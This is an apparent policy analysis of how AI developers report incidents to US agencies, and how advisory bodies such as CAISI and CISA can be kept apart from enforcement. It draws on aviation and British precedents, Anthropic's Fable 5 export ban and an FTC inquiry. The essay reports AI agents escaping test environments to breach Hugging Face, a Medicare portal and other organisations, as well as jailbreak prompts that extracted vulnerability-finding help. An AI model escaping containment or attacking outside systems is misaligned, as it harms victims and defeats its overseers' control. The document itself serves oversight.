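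The same report nevertheless concludes that sharing improved over the two years and that agencies generally shared in a timely way. It counts information as timely if it arrives in real time "or as quickly as operationally possible", so a slow agency can meet this standard if it had no faster way of working. A second Treasury office, which passes warnings to banks, was satisfied with the information it received.

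The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is also more positive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) finds that the 2015 Act has helped threat information move between the government and everyone else. According to the report, organisations outside the government had no readily available way to share such information before the Act. Much of GAO's evidence concerns whether agencies wrote and followed the required procedures, which doesn't show whether anyone used the warnings they sent out.

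Few users have said how well the service works. For the 2025 review, investigators asked 135 participants for feedback, and ten private participants and no federal ones replied. Those ten found the service useful and effective, but they may not be typical, since people who like a service may be more willing to answer questions about it.

Shared indicators have clearly mattered in some cases. In the SolarWinds breach, attackers hid malicious code in a widely used network management program. Organisations shared samples of the code, which allowed CISA and a military cyber unit to analyse its variants and trace their origins. The samples were useful because analysts studied them and connected them with other evidence, and an AI developer would want a government to do the same with its report.

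The record is discouraging for supporters of a classified exchange. CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a few infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024. It had concluded that the likely successes did not justify the technology and staff time that using classified indicators required. The department still had 1,991 active security clearances for people in the private sector that year. But CISA was sharing technical details of attacks on networks, and the sort of advice the nuclear agency gave Anthropic may be far more useful per item.

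The Justice Department told the inspectors that some companies still believe cooperating with law enforcement could hurt their business or bring trouble from regulators. Senior prosecutors asked by auditors generally couldn't recall any case in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence in a criminal prosecution. That should reassure companies a little, but the department doesn't track such cases, and companies also worry about regulators and private lawsuits.

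The automated service was built for millions of short, machine-readable entries, whereas an AI developer might have five incidents a year, each needing pages of explanation. The number of reports would therefore be a poor measure of whether an AI channel works. Better measures would be how long officials took to reply and whether anyone changed anything as a result. CISA's new threat intelligence platform is supposed to offer more tailored information, but the agency designed it, like the automated service, for network threats.

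### Three AI cases from 2026

No comparable statistics exist for AI developers. The available evidence comes from incidents that became public, including three well-known ones from spring and summer 2026. The table gives the dates that can be confirmed. A dash marks a missing date and doesn't mean nobody was told.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When victims knew | When government knew | When the public knew |
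|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | — | 16 July, from Hugging Face; about 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | June | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July, from Anthropic |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of that report. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after the attack ended. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this within about a day. Detailed reports from OpenAI and two outside research groups followed on 26 August, 44 days after the attack.

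OpenAI told the public quickly once it had made the connection, but it took much longer to notice it. EconoTimes reports that the models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so the company had evidence on its own machines. Hugging Face could see only that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and service credentials. OpenAI had also noticed irregular activity in May. If that was an early sign of the same problem, the company took at least seven weeks to recognise it.

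The delay was longer in Anthropic's case. According to the Anadolu Agency, the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the earliest occurred between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure on 30 July. How long Anthropic kept quiet depends on when its staff found out. If they knew in April, the company withheld a warning from other developers for three months or more. If they found out in late July while checking old records, the company reported promptly but had been monitoring its tests badly. A sharing agreement would help with withheld warnings but not with poor monitoring, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

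The Medicare case would be the most useful test of whether developers call officials promptly, because it is the one that involved a government's own systems. But only the month is confirmed, so the delay can't yet be calculated, and it would be unfair to assume either that OpenAI called the Australian authorities at once or that it didn't.

The government column, which matters most for judging advisory channels, is empty in all three rows. CISA or CAISI may have been called well before the public was told, but confidential calls rarely leave a public record. Only the companies' own announcements can be confirmed. In the Hugging Face case, the first public warning came from the victim, and no ISAC, testing institute or agency appears to have issued it.

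Three cases can't show how often developers report. The public eventually heard about every serious incident in those months if there were three, but only a tenth of them if there were thirty. Any incidents the public didn't hear about probably also differ from the known ones. Each of these three cases involved an outside organisation whose staff might have noticed something and complained. When an agent escapes its test environment but stays on the developer's own servers, nobody outside the company is likely to find out.

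The average delay in disclosed cases is also misleadingly short, because it leaves out the slowest companies, which haven't disclosed yet. A company that found a breach in June 2026 and still hasn't disclosed it in December has waited at least five months, but its delay can't be counted until it does.

The government's side of the exchange is a little easier to see. The October guidance on control incidents came about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and any developer can use it. In December the NSA acted on the encryption findings that developers had reported. Government testing has led to faster results. For example, it found a weakness in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day. However, there seems to be no public example of officials quickly turning one developer's incident report into a specific warning to the others.

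### Fewer people to answer

Voluntary sharing requires competent staff to read the reports as well as developers willing to send them. CISA's workforce fell 28 per cent in 2025, from about 3,300 in January to 2,389 in December. MeriTalk reports that the acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress in March 2026 that staffing had fallen further during that year's Department of Homeland Security shutdown, but he gave no new figure. Andersen planned to hire 300 people, according to The Record. Even if they had all started in December 2025 and nobody else had left, CISA would still have had about 600 fewer people than in January.

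In August 2026 a group of House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They warned in their letter that the losses came just as attacks on critical infrastructure were increasing (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). The signatories oppose the administration, but the fall in staff numbers isn't in dispute. It is harder to tell how many of those who left had worked on information sharing.

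Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) quotes one person whose experience was better than the headline suggests. Sam Visner, who chairs the board of the space industry's ISAC, said that people at CISA and its parent department had worked very closely with his centre despite the cuts. Good relationships can survive staff cuts, at least for a while, if the right people stay.

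In 2018, a staff shortage in the project office led CISA to shut down the dashboard that counted the indicators shared through its automated service. When investigators later asked how many indicators the service had shared in 2019 and 2020, CISA's staff had to ask a contractor to query the system, and the investigators couldn't confirm the answer. Without the dashboard, CISA had no reliable way to tell whether the service was growing.

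CAISI, the government's main technical office for advanced AI, is much smaller. Its budget of about $10 million a year has to cover testing, guidelines and relations with every developer. CISA spends more than that, about $12 million a year, just to run its automated service, which forwards indicators to roughly a hundred direct participants. CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, but those people have other work, and an incident may need their attention outside working hours.

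### How many offices to call

Suppose an agent escapes from a test on a Saturday night, exploits an unknown flaw in a widely used program and gets into a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer's first call should be to the hospital. After that, under the arrangements in place from January 2027, its list might look like this:

- CISA and the FBI, about the break-in
- CAISI and the NSA, about what the agent did without permission and why
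- CERT/CC or CISA's new reporting platform, about the flaw in the program
- California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office, if the event meets their definition
- the European AI Office, if the model is on the European market and the incident falls under its rules

That could mean contacting eight government or government-supported offices before warning any competitor. Some of the calls are voluntary, and a tired engineer will probably drop those first, even though they include the calls most likely to reach someone who understands AI agents. The offices also need different information, since CERT/CC needs enough detail to reproduce the flaw, while California needs a short, plain statement.

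Infrastructure companies have had similar trouble with CISA alone. GAO found that they complained of slow replies to their requests and of not knowing how the agency was organised or whom to work with, according to Defense Daily's *Critical Infrastructure Stakeholders Cite Challenges In Working With CISA, GAO Reports*. A young AI company is unlikely to find the right person across eight agencies if electricity companies with years of experience can't find the right person at CISA.

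### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that might reduce the confusion. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Trump said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It will also consult consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

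Clayton's colleagues on the Force are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. That gives the Force direct access to the people who can make a department cooperate, which CAISI has never had.

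The Force's formal task is to write a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where banks worked out risk models with their regulators. He also said the Force would review existing law and consider what Congress might do.

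CISA was missing from the announcement, which is odd for a body meant to work with infrastructure operators. None of the four named leaders comes from an agency that deals with those companies every day, but Clayton set up and led a law firm's cybersecurity practice, so he will know how companies decide what to disclose. CISA's staff may still be helping without public credit, and its name was on the October guidance and the December statement about encryption.

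So far the Force has mostly organised itself and held meetings. At its first meeting it created three subcommittees, including one to coordinate with private infrastructure operators. After further meetings in November and early December, it had not announced any rules, any legal protections, or a telephone number for developers with urgent problems.

### One point of contact or several

With a single office for AI incidents, a developer's engineers could report an escaped agent in one call and go back to containing it. If two companies reported similar escapes in the same week, the same person might read both reports and see the connection. Developers would also know who was responsible if nobody replied.

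But the automated service shows the risks of having one office collect everything. CISA says some organisations avoid large, unsorted collections of indicators and prefer smaller ones chosen for their industry. A general AI office could likewise send every developer, bank and hospital the same bulletin. It would also be a single point of failure. When CISA stopped promoting its service, no other office had the job of recruiting participants. If an AI office lost a third of its staff, developers could have no other office to go to.

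Specialist offices can assess the reports they receive. An engineer at CAISI might read an agent's records and see that it had spent days looking for a way out of its environment. An analyst at the NSA might recognise the foreign group whose activity followed office hours, and someone at CISA would know which hospitals use the vulnerable program. A general call centre would have to pass the report to all three, and some technical detail is usually lost when people relay a report.

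Nobody seems to have measured which arrangement for sharing threat information works best. In 2023 GAO criticised the government's plans because they didn't include an assessment of whether to replace existing methods with a centralised or sector-based approach. It warned that long-standing problems would probably continue until officials dealt with such weaknesses. Adding AI offices to the existing ones without that assessment may repeat the mistake.

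The best arrangement is probably one telephone number that connects developers to several kinds of specialist. CAISI already does something like this for testing, since a developer deals with CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce brings in the other agencies. For incidents, someone would need to answer at all hours, send the report to the right specialists within an hour or two, and tell the developer who has it. Developers who already know an expert at CAISI or the NSA should still be able to call that person directly.

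CISA is the most practical place for the contact desk. It already runs a central hub that monitors threats to infrastructure, and companies generally have to use the Department of Homeland Security's process to keep the 2015 Act's full protection from lawsuits. But CISA's playbook excludes AI safety risks and the agency has lost many of its staff, so it would need CAISI staff on the desk and money to pay for them. The Force can't run the desk itself, because its leaders all have other full-time jobs and its main assignment is to write a report. It could still order the agencies to set up the desk and settle which of them pays.

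Developers might welcome a shared desk less than the engineers would. A company can currently tell CAISI about a near-miss without telling the FBI, and it may value that choice more than the time a single call would save. If the desk also sent every report to investigators, some companies would stop calling.

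## Whether advice can be kept apart from enforcement

Advice and enforcement can damage each other. A developer that expects a fine or a ban will keep bad news to itself, so an adviser with close ties to an enforcement body will hear less. An adviser that avoids this by staying on good terms with developers comes to depend on their goodwill. It may soften its findings so that it is invited back, and developers may cite its involvement as proof that they were careful. It is hard to solve both problems at once. Separating the adviser from the enforcement body reassures developers, but if the adviser then finds something alarming, it may have nobody to tell.

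### When a report is worth the risk

Simple arithmetic shows how the fear of punishment works. Suppose a developer has had an incident that would bring a fine, F, if the enforcement body heard about it. The body hears anyway, from a victim, an employee or a journalist, with probability d. If it doesn't, and the developer has told an adviser, its report leaks to the enforcement body with probability q. The adviser's help is worth B to the developer. If the developer says nothing and the enforcement body finds out, the developer pays an extra penalty, P, for concealment.

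A developer that reports gains B and pays the fine with probability d + (1 − d)q. A developer that stays silent pays both F and P with probability d. The amount dF appears on both sides and cancels out, so reporting pays when:

B + dP > (1 − d)qF

Suppose a developer faces a fine of $10 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that the enforcement body would find out even without a report. If half of all reports leak, reporting adds 0.8 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $4 million, to the expected fine, and few advisers can offer help worth that much. If only one report in twenty leaks, the added amount falls to $0.4 million. A concealment penalty of $20 million would add $4 million to the expected cost of staying silent, so even at the higher leak rate any useful help would make reporting worthwhile.

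| Chance of discovery anyway (d) | Chance that a report leaks (q) | Concealment penalty (P) | Help must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | None | $4 million |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | None | $0.4 million |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $20 million | Nothing |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | $20 million | $4.5 million |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | $20 million | $0.09 million |

The last two rows describe an agent that escapes its test but stays on the developer's own servers, where outsiders have almost no chance of noticing it. Protecting the report from leaks does much more to encourage the developer to report the escape than threatening a large penalty, which the developer doesn't expect to pay.

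These numbers are invented, and the model is incomplete. Lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity may cost more than the fine. A risk-averse company will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster. Nobody knows q, so lawyers will estimate it from what happened to the last company that reported. B also counts only the developer's own gain. A report that saves ten competitors from the same mistake is worth no more to the company that files it, so developers would probably report too little even without fines.

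### NASA and the pilots

American aviation officials made reporting less risky for pilots by having an agency that can't punish them collect the reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

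The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, mostly with the FAA's money.

A pilot who climbs through his assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for his name and telephone number. NASA's analysts read the report and may call him with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, post it back to him and keep no copy. They remove anything else that might identify him before adding the report to a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as confusing lights at an airport, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

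Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar and record a violation, but it will not normally fine the pilot or suspend his licence if he filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show that he was unfit to fly, and he has had no other violation in the previous five years. The returned strip is his proof that he filed in time.

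The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with names attached, and the FAA gets both. These exceptions stop people from using the scheme to hide the worst conduct, and pilots know about them before they file a report.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. That is good evidence that people will confess to an intermediary they trust, but the reports are poor evidence of how often things go wrong, and NASA warns readers not to use them to estimate frequency. It doesn't verify most of them, and airline crews file far more than their share. Pilots also have more reason to report errors that radar has probably recorded, because they may need the protection. A rise in reports of altitude errors may therefore mean that pilots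 are making more of them or that the FAA has become better at catching them.

The scheme would be harder to run for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an account of how an agent escaped from a very large training cluster could come from only a few companies. NASA also protects individuals, who could lose their licences, while most proposals for AI concern reports by companies. If a scheme took reports from individual engineers, the person reporting would be harder to identify, because there are more engineers than companies. It would also bring to light incidents that their employers had decided not to report, which is one reason employers might oppose it.

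### The British agreement

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, an advisory body, helps companies remove intruders after a cyberattack. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, may later fine the same companies for security failures that let the intruders in. In September 2023 the heads of the two bodies signed a memorandum of understanding on what information each would share with the other.

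The centre promised not to pass on information an organisation had shared in confidence without that organisation's consent. The regulator promised to give the centre anonymised information about the attacks reported to it, and details of particular cases where appropriate, for example when an attack mattered to the whole country. If both were dealing with the same incident, they would try not to hinder the people repairing the damage. The regulator also said it would encourage companies to work with the centre, including by taking this into account when it set a penalty.

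The regulator can therefore share information fairly freely with the adviser, but the adviser needs consent to share it with the regulator. In the calculation, the agreement lowers q and may lower F. One fine suggests how much the second promise could be worth. In August 2024 the regulator provisionally decided to fine Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £6.09 million over a ransomware attack. The final fine in March 2025 was £3.07 million, and the regulator listed the company's early engagement with the centre among its reasons for the reduction. It gave other reasons too, so it is not known how much of the reduction was due to that engagement.

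The agreement is a statement of intent between two public bodies, not a law, so a company could probably not enforce it in court, and it doesn't bind other regulators. A company that loses personal data usually still has to tell the regulator within 72 hours, so confidentiality protects what it tells the centre about the attack but doesn't keep the attack secret from the regulator. No comparable published agreement seems to cover what developers tell UK AISI.

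Even so, an AI adviser could copy this arrangement in a few months. An American version would be harder to negotiate because more bodies would have to sign. A promise between CAISI and the export-control officials in its own department would be a start, but it would not bind the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department or the fifty state attorneys general.

### CISA's two jobs

CISA, by contrast, has moved towards combining the two roles. For most companies it has been purely an adviser, although it also regulated security at chemical plants until Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, it will also receive compulsory reports. Companies covered by the implementing rule will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

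CISA won't be able to fine a company that stays silent. It can first ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the company to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The act restricts how the government may use information that a company reports on time, but CISA may give information it obtained by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. Congress thus made this risk low for companies that report and much higher for those that CISA has to subpoena.

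This is a sensible answer to the first problem, at least on paper. The same office can receive compulsory reports without scaring companies away if the law treats a prompt report much better than a late one. The effect on CISA's informal conversations is less clear. A company's security manager may call an analyst she knows on the first night of an attack, before anyone has decided whether the incident is reportable. If the analyst's colleagues can later issue a subpoena, the company's lawyers may want to be on that call. CISA also has to share compulsory reports with other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, so more people will know about them even if the law limits what they may do with them.

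The rule that would bring all this into effect is long overdue. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, and Congress had required a final rule by October 2025. The agency missed that deadline and set a target of May 2026, but in early December 2026 no final rule appeared to be in force. The proposal would probably cover large AI developers as part of the information technology sector, but only for cyber incidents, so it would not cover a case where a model deceived its developer without breaking into anything. Until there is a final rule, nobody can check whether companies speak less freely to an adviser that can also subpoena them.

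### How two Anthropic models went offline

The American government's clearest test of the boundary between advice and enforcement came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, stopped foreigners from using two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted organisations, and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, was for everyone else.

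Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to a Bloomberg account carried by News Times (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

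Export officials call this an "is informed" letter, because it privately informs a single company that the company now needs a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau had never sent one this broad.

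The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted people from every country. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, and the bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that foreign companies use those answers to copy the model by distillation. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on whether the order was legal.

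#### Whose warning it was

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Then, on Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call they had scheduled about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's most advanced models.

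Other accounts make the warning look less accidental. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon confirms only that governments often consult it about security risks. The Decoder reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called top White House officials together after the warnings.

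None of these accounts mentions an ISAC, CISA's collaborative or the Frontier Model Forum. The warning seems to have reached the government through executives who could reach a cabinet member by phone. CAISI's role is less clear. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reports.

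Kessler described which office assesses models, but the published account of his testimony doesn't give CAISI's findings or the date it reached them. Transformer's earlier account, in which CAISI's tests had little influence, may therefore be correct. That would be awkward for CAISI, because the order was the biggest decision yet about a model it had tested. It would also be awkward if Kessler meant that CAISI's work did justify the order, because CAISI tests models by consent and would have helped to punish a developer that had cooperated with it.

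Anthropic itself was another source of information. It had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that the longer list damaged trust and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. There is no evidence that the list was a formal basis for the order. But the NSA also advises developers and wants their confidence, and a developer may conclude that information it shares to get advice can hurt it when the agency pushes for restrictions.

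#### What each side says

The government says it tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and dismissed the problem as isolated. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique, although it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company.

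By Anthropic's account, the government gave it little chance to respond. A company source said that officials called at 1 pm, cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes came after the formal order, so the sequence is not settled. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. By then Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned release and that they had not objected.

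Most of the public technical evidence supports Anthropic's view that the weakness was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable wrote code to exploit a vulnerability, every model the company tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that the government had overreacted. However, Anthropic chose both the comparison models and the outside expert, and the government may hold classified evidence.

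The government had better reason to think that Anthropic could do something about the weakness. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. This took about two weeks, so Anthropic could have met a demand to fix the problem within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the model.

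Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In a public post, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

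#### What developers may have learned

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. The calculation shows why if the invented $10 million fine is replaced with an equally invented $500 million loss from a product ban. With the chance of discovery still at one in five, reporting adds $20 million to the developer's expected loss even if only one report in twenty leaks. Good confidentiality rules can make a moderate fine tolerable, but they help much less when the penalty is large enough to threaten the company.

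Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in a partner when it found a weakness in that partner's product. It told both the partner and the government, and within a day the partner had lost its newest models. Another company in the same position might tell only the developer next time. The government would then hear less from companies that find weaknesses in others' models, as well as from the developers themselves.

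Anthropic promised to share more with officials after the ban. It said it would notify them quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and give them earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. A firm threat can evidently make a company promise openness when it needs permission to sell its product. It is harder to know whether the company's engineers will be as candid about uncertain findings that no outsider could discover, where officials depend most on goodwill.

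The government has also let the threat of restrictions put pressure on developers to join its voluntary review of new models. When a congressman asked how it could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that he also called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards.

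On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. The company said publicly that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", Axios reported. When a company and officials agree on a limit in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the government gave advice or an instruction.

Members of both parties asked for clearer rules. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask who had evaluated the models, when officials first raised their concerns with the developer and through what channel (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Five Democratic senators followed with a letter on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted the government to define the roles of CAISI, the NSA and CISA, and to give companies notice, a chance to present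 technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked what authority officials have to request changes to a model informally while raising the possibility of export controls.

Those requests would make the link between advice and enforcement more predictable, but would not separate the two. The barriers in Hersman's plan would separate them more firmly. They would not have prevented the June order, because Amazon's warning would have come from outside her centre, but with them in place Anthropic could have been sure that its own list of partners would not count against it.

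The June executive order is a smaller example of the same mixture. It invites developers to share models and software flaws, but it also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Congress and the president presumably had criminals in mind, and federal hacking law generally requires intent, so a developer whose agent escapes by accident is an unlikely defendant, but its lawyers will still read both parts of the order before they let anyone contact CAISI.

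### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law and has no duty to advise developers on safety. In the summer of 2026 it began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that officials are looking for unfair or deceptive conduct and that such investigations can end in civil penalties.

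About two weeks later the commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the commission asked for marketing material and reportedly plans to question senior executives. The day before that report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

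The commission could learn about the main incidents from the news, and there is no public sign that CAISI, CISA or any other adviser told it anything. Its subpoenas still matter to advisory channels because a company usually keeps a copy of what it sends. If a developer wrote CAISI a frank account of why an agent escaped, the commission could subpoena the developer's copy. A promise of confidentiality from CAISI would not protect that copy. The developer would need a law that protects the document wherever it is held. The 2015 Act does this only in part, and only for cyber threat indicators.

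A deception inquiry also makes frank reports unusually risky, because investigators will compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its staff knew. An engineer's note to a government tester that a safeguard "fails more often than we thought" could be the strongest evidence in the case. Developers might respond by making more modest public claims, which would be good for consumers, or by putting fewer candid assessments in writing.

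The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. He is entitled to do both jobs, and someone who enforces consumer law may have useful advice about it. But the commission has subpoenaed OpenAI, and if the company's staff tell the Force about a new incident, they are telling a body that the commission's chairman helps lead. No published rule seems to limit what he may do with information he hears there. He could step out of discussions about particular incidents, or the Force could promise in writing not to collect incident reports and could tell companies where to send them instead.

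The case against separating advice from enforcement is that the public needs both. A company that misled its customers about the safety of its product shouldn't escape investigation because it cooperated with CAISI. Enforcement can also strengthen voluntary reporting by raising d, the chance that the truth will come out anyway. The difficulty arises when investigators use the adviser's files instead of finding their own evidence.

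### Advisers who depend on goodwill

The second conflict is harder to see, because an adviser who softens a finding rarely leaves a record of it. One well-documented case is in aviation, where airlines can report their own violations directly to the FAA under a programme separate from NASA's. The FAA normally doesn't fine an airline that stops the violation, reports it promptly and fixes the cause.

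In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It should have grounded them immediately, but it kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, while the disclosure protected it from a penalty. Other FAA inspectors objected and eventually went to Congress. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the local FAA office and the airline, which paid a $7.5 million settlement in 2009. The FAA had ample power to punish Southwest, so such power doesn't prevent this kind of closeness. CAISI doesn't have that power, and it needs the developer's consent for its next test.

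No comparable case is public for an AI institute, but the June episode gave two reasons to watch for one. On the day of the ban, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that the American government and UK AISI were among those who had tested its safeguards before release. When the ban ended, Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought well of safeguards that its own department had treated as inadequate.

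CAISI's judgement may have been entirely right, but the public has it from the company under test, without the number of attacks CAISI tried or how many succeeded. A short endorsement like this is useful to a developer in a dispute and to officials who want to explain why they lifted a ban. An institute that doesn't want either side to use its work as a defence could publish its own summary whenever a company or an official cites that work. It could leave out details that would help an attacker and still say how it tested, what it found and what it didn't examine.

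Money and access also make evaluators dependent on developers, though less visibly. After the ban, Anthropic promised the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research, along with staff to work beside the evaluators. This is valuable to an office as small as CAISI and may improve its tests, but a finding that Anthropic dislikes could put the computing power for the next test at risk. Congress could remove much of that pressure by paying for the computing power itself.

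UK AISI published embarrassing results about Mythos 5 even though it needed Anthropic's consent to test the next model, which is some evidence against the pessimistic view. It was excluded from the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. That looks like the punishment an adviser would fear, but the reason may instead be the White House's reported wish to have American authorities test new models first.

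An adviser also needs to know when it must break confidence. Suppose CAISI's testers find that a model about to go on sale can help an amateur make a weapon, and the developer refuses to delay. The testers will share the blame for any harm if they say nothing, but if they call the export-control bureau, every other developer will hear about it and may share less with CAISI. NASA tells pilots in advance which reports it will pass on and to whom. CAISI and the developers could write a similar list into their agreements, which might cover an imminent danger to life, a serious crime, and a false statement to the testers. The list would have to be short, because each addition raises the chance that a developer's lawyers will advise it not to share information.
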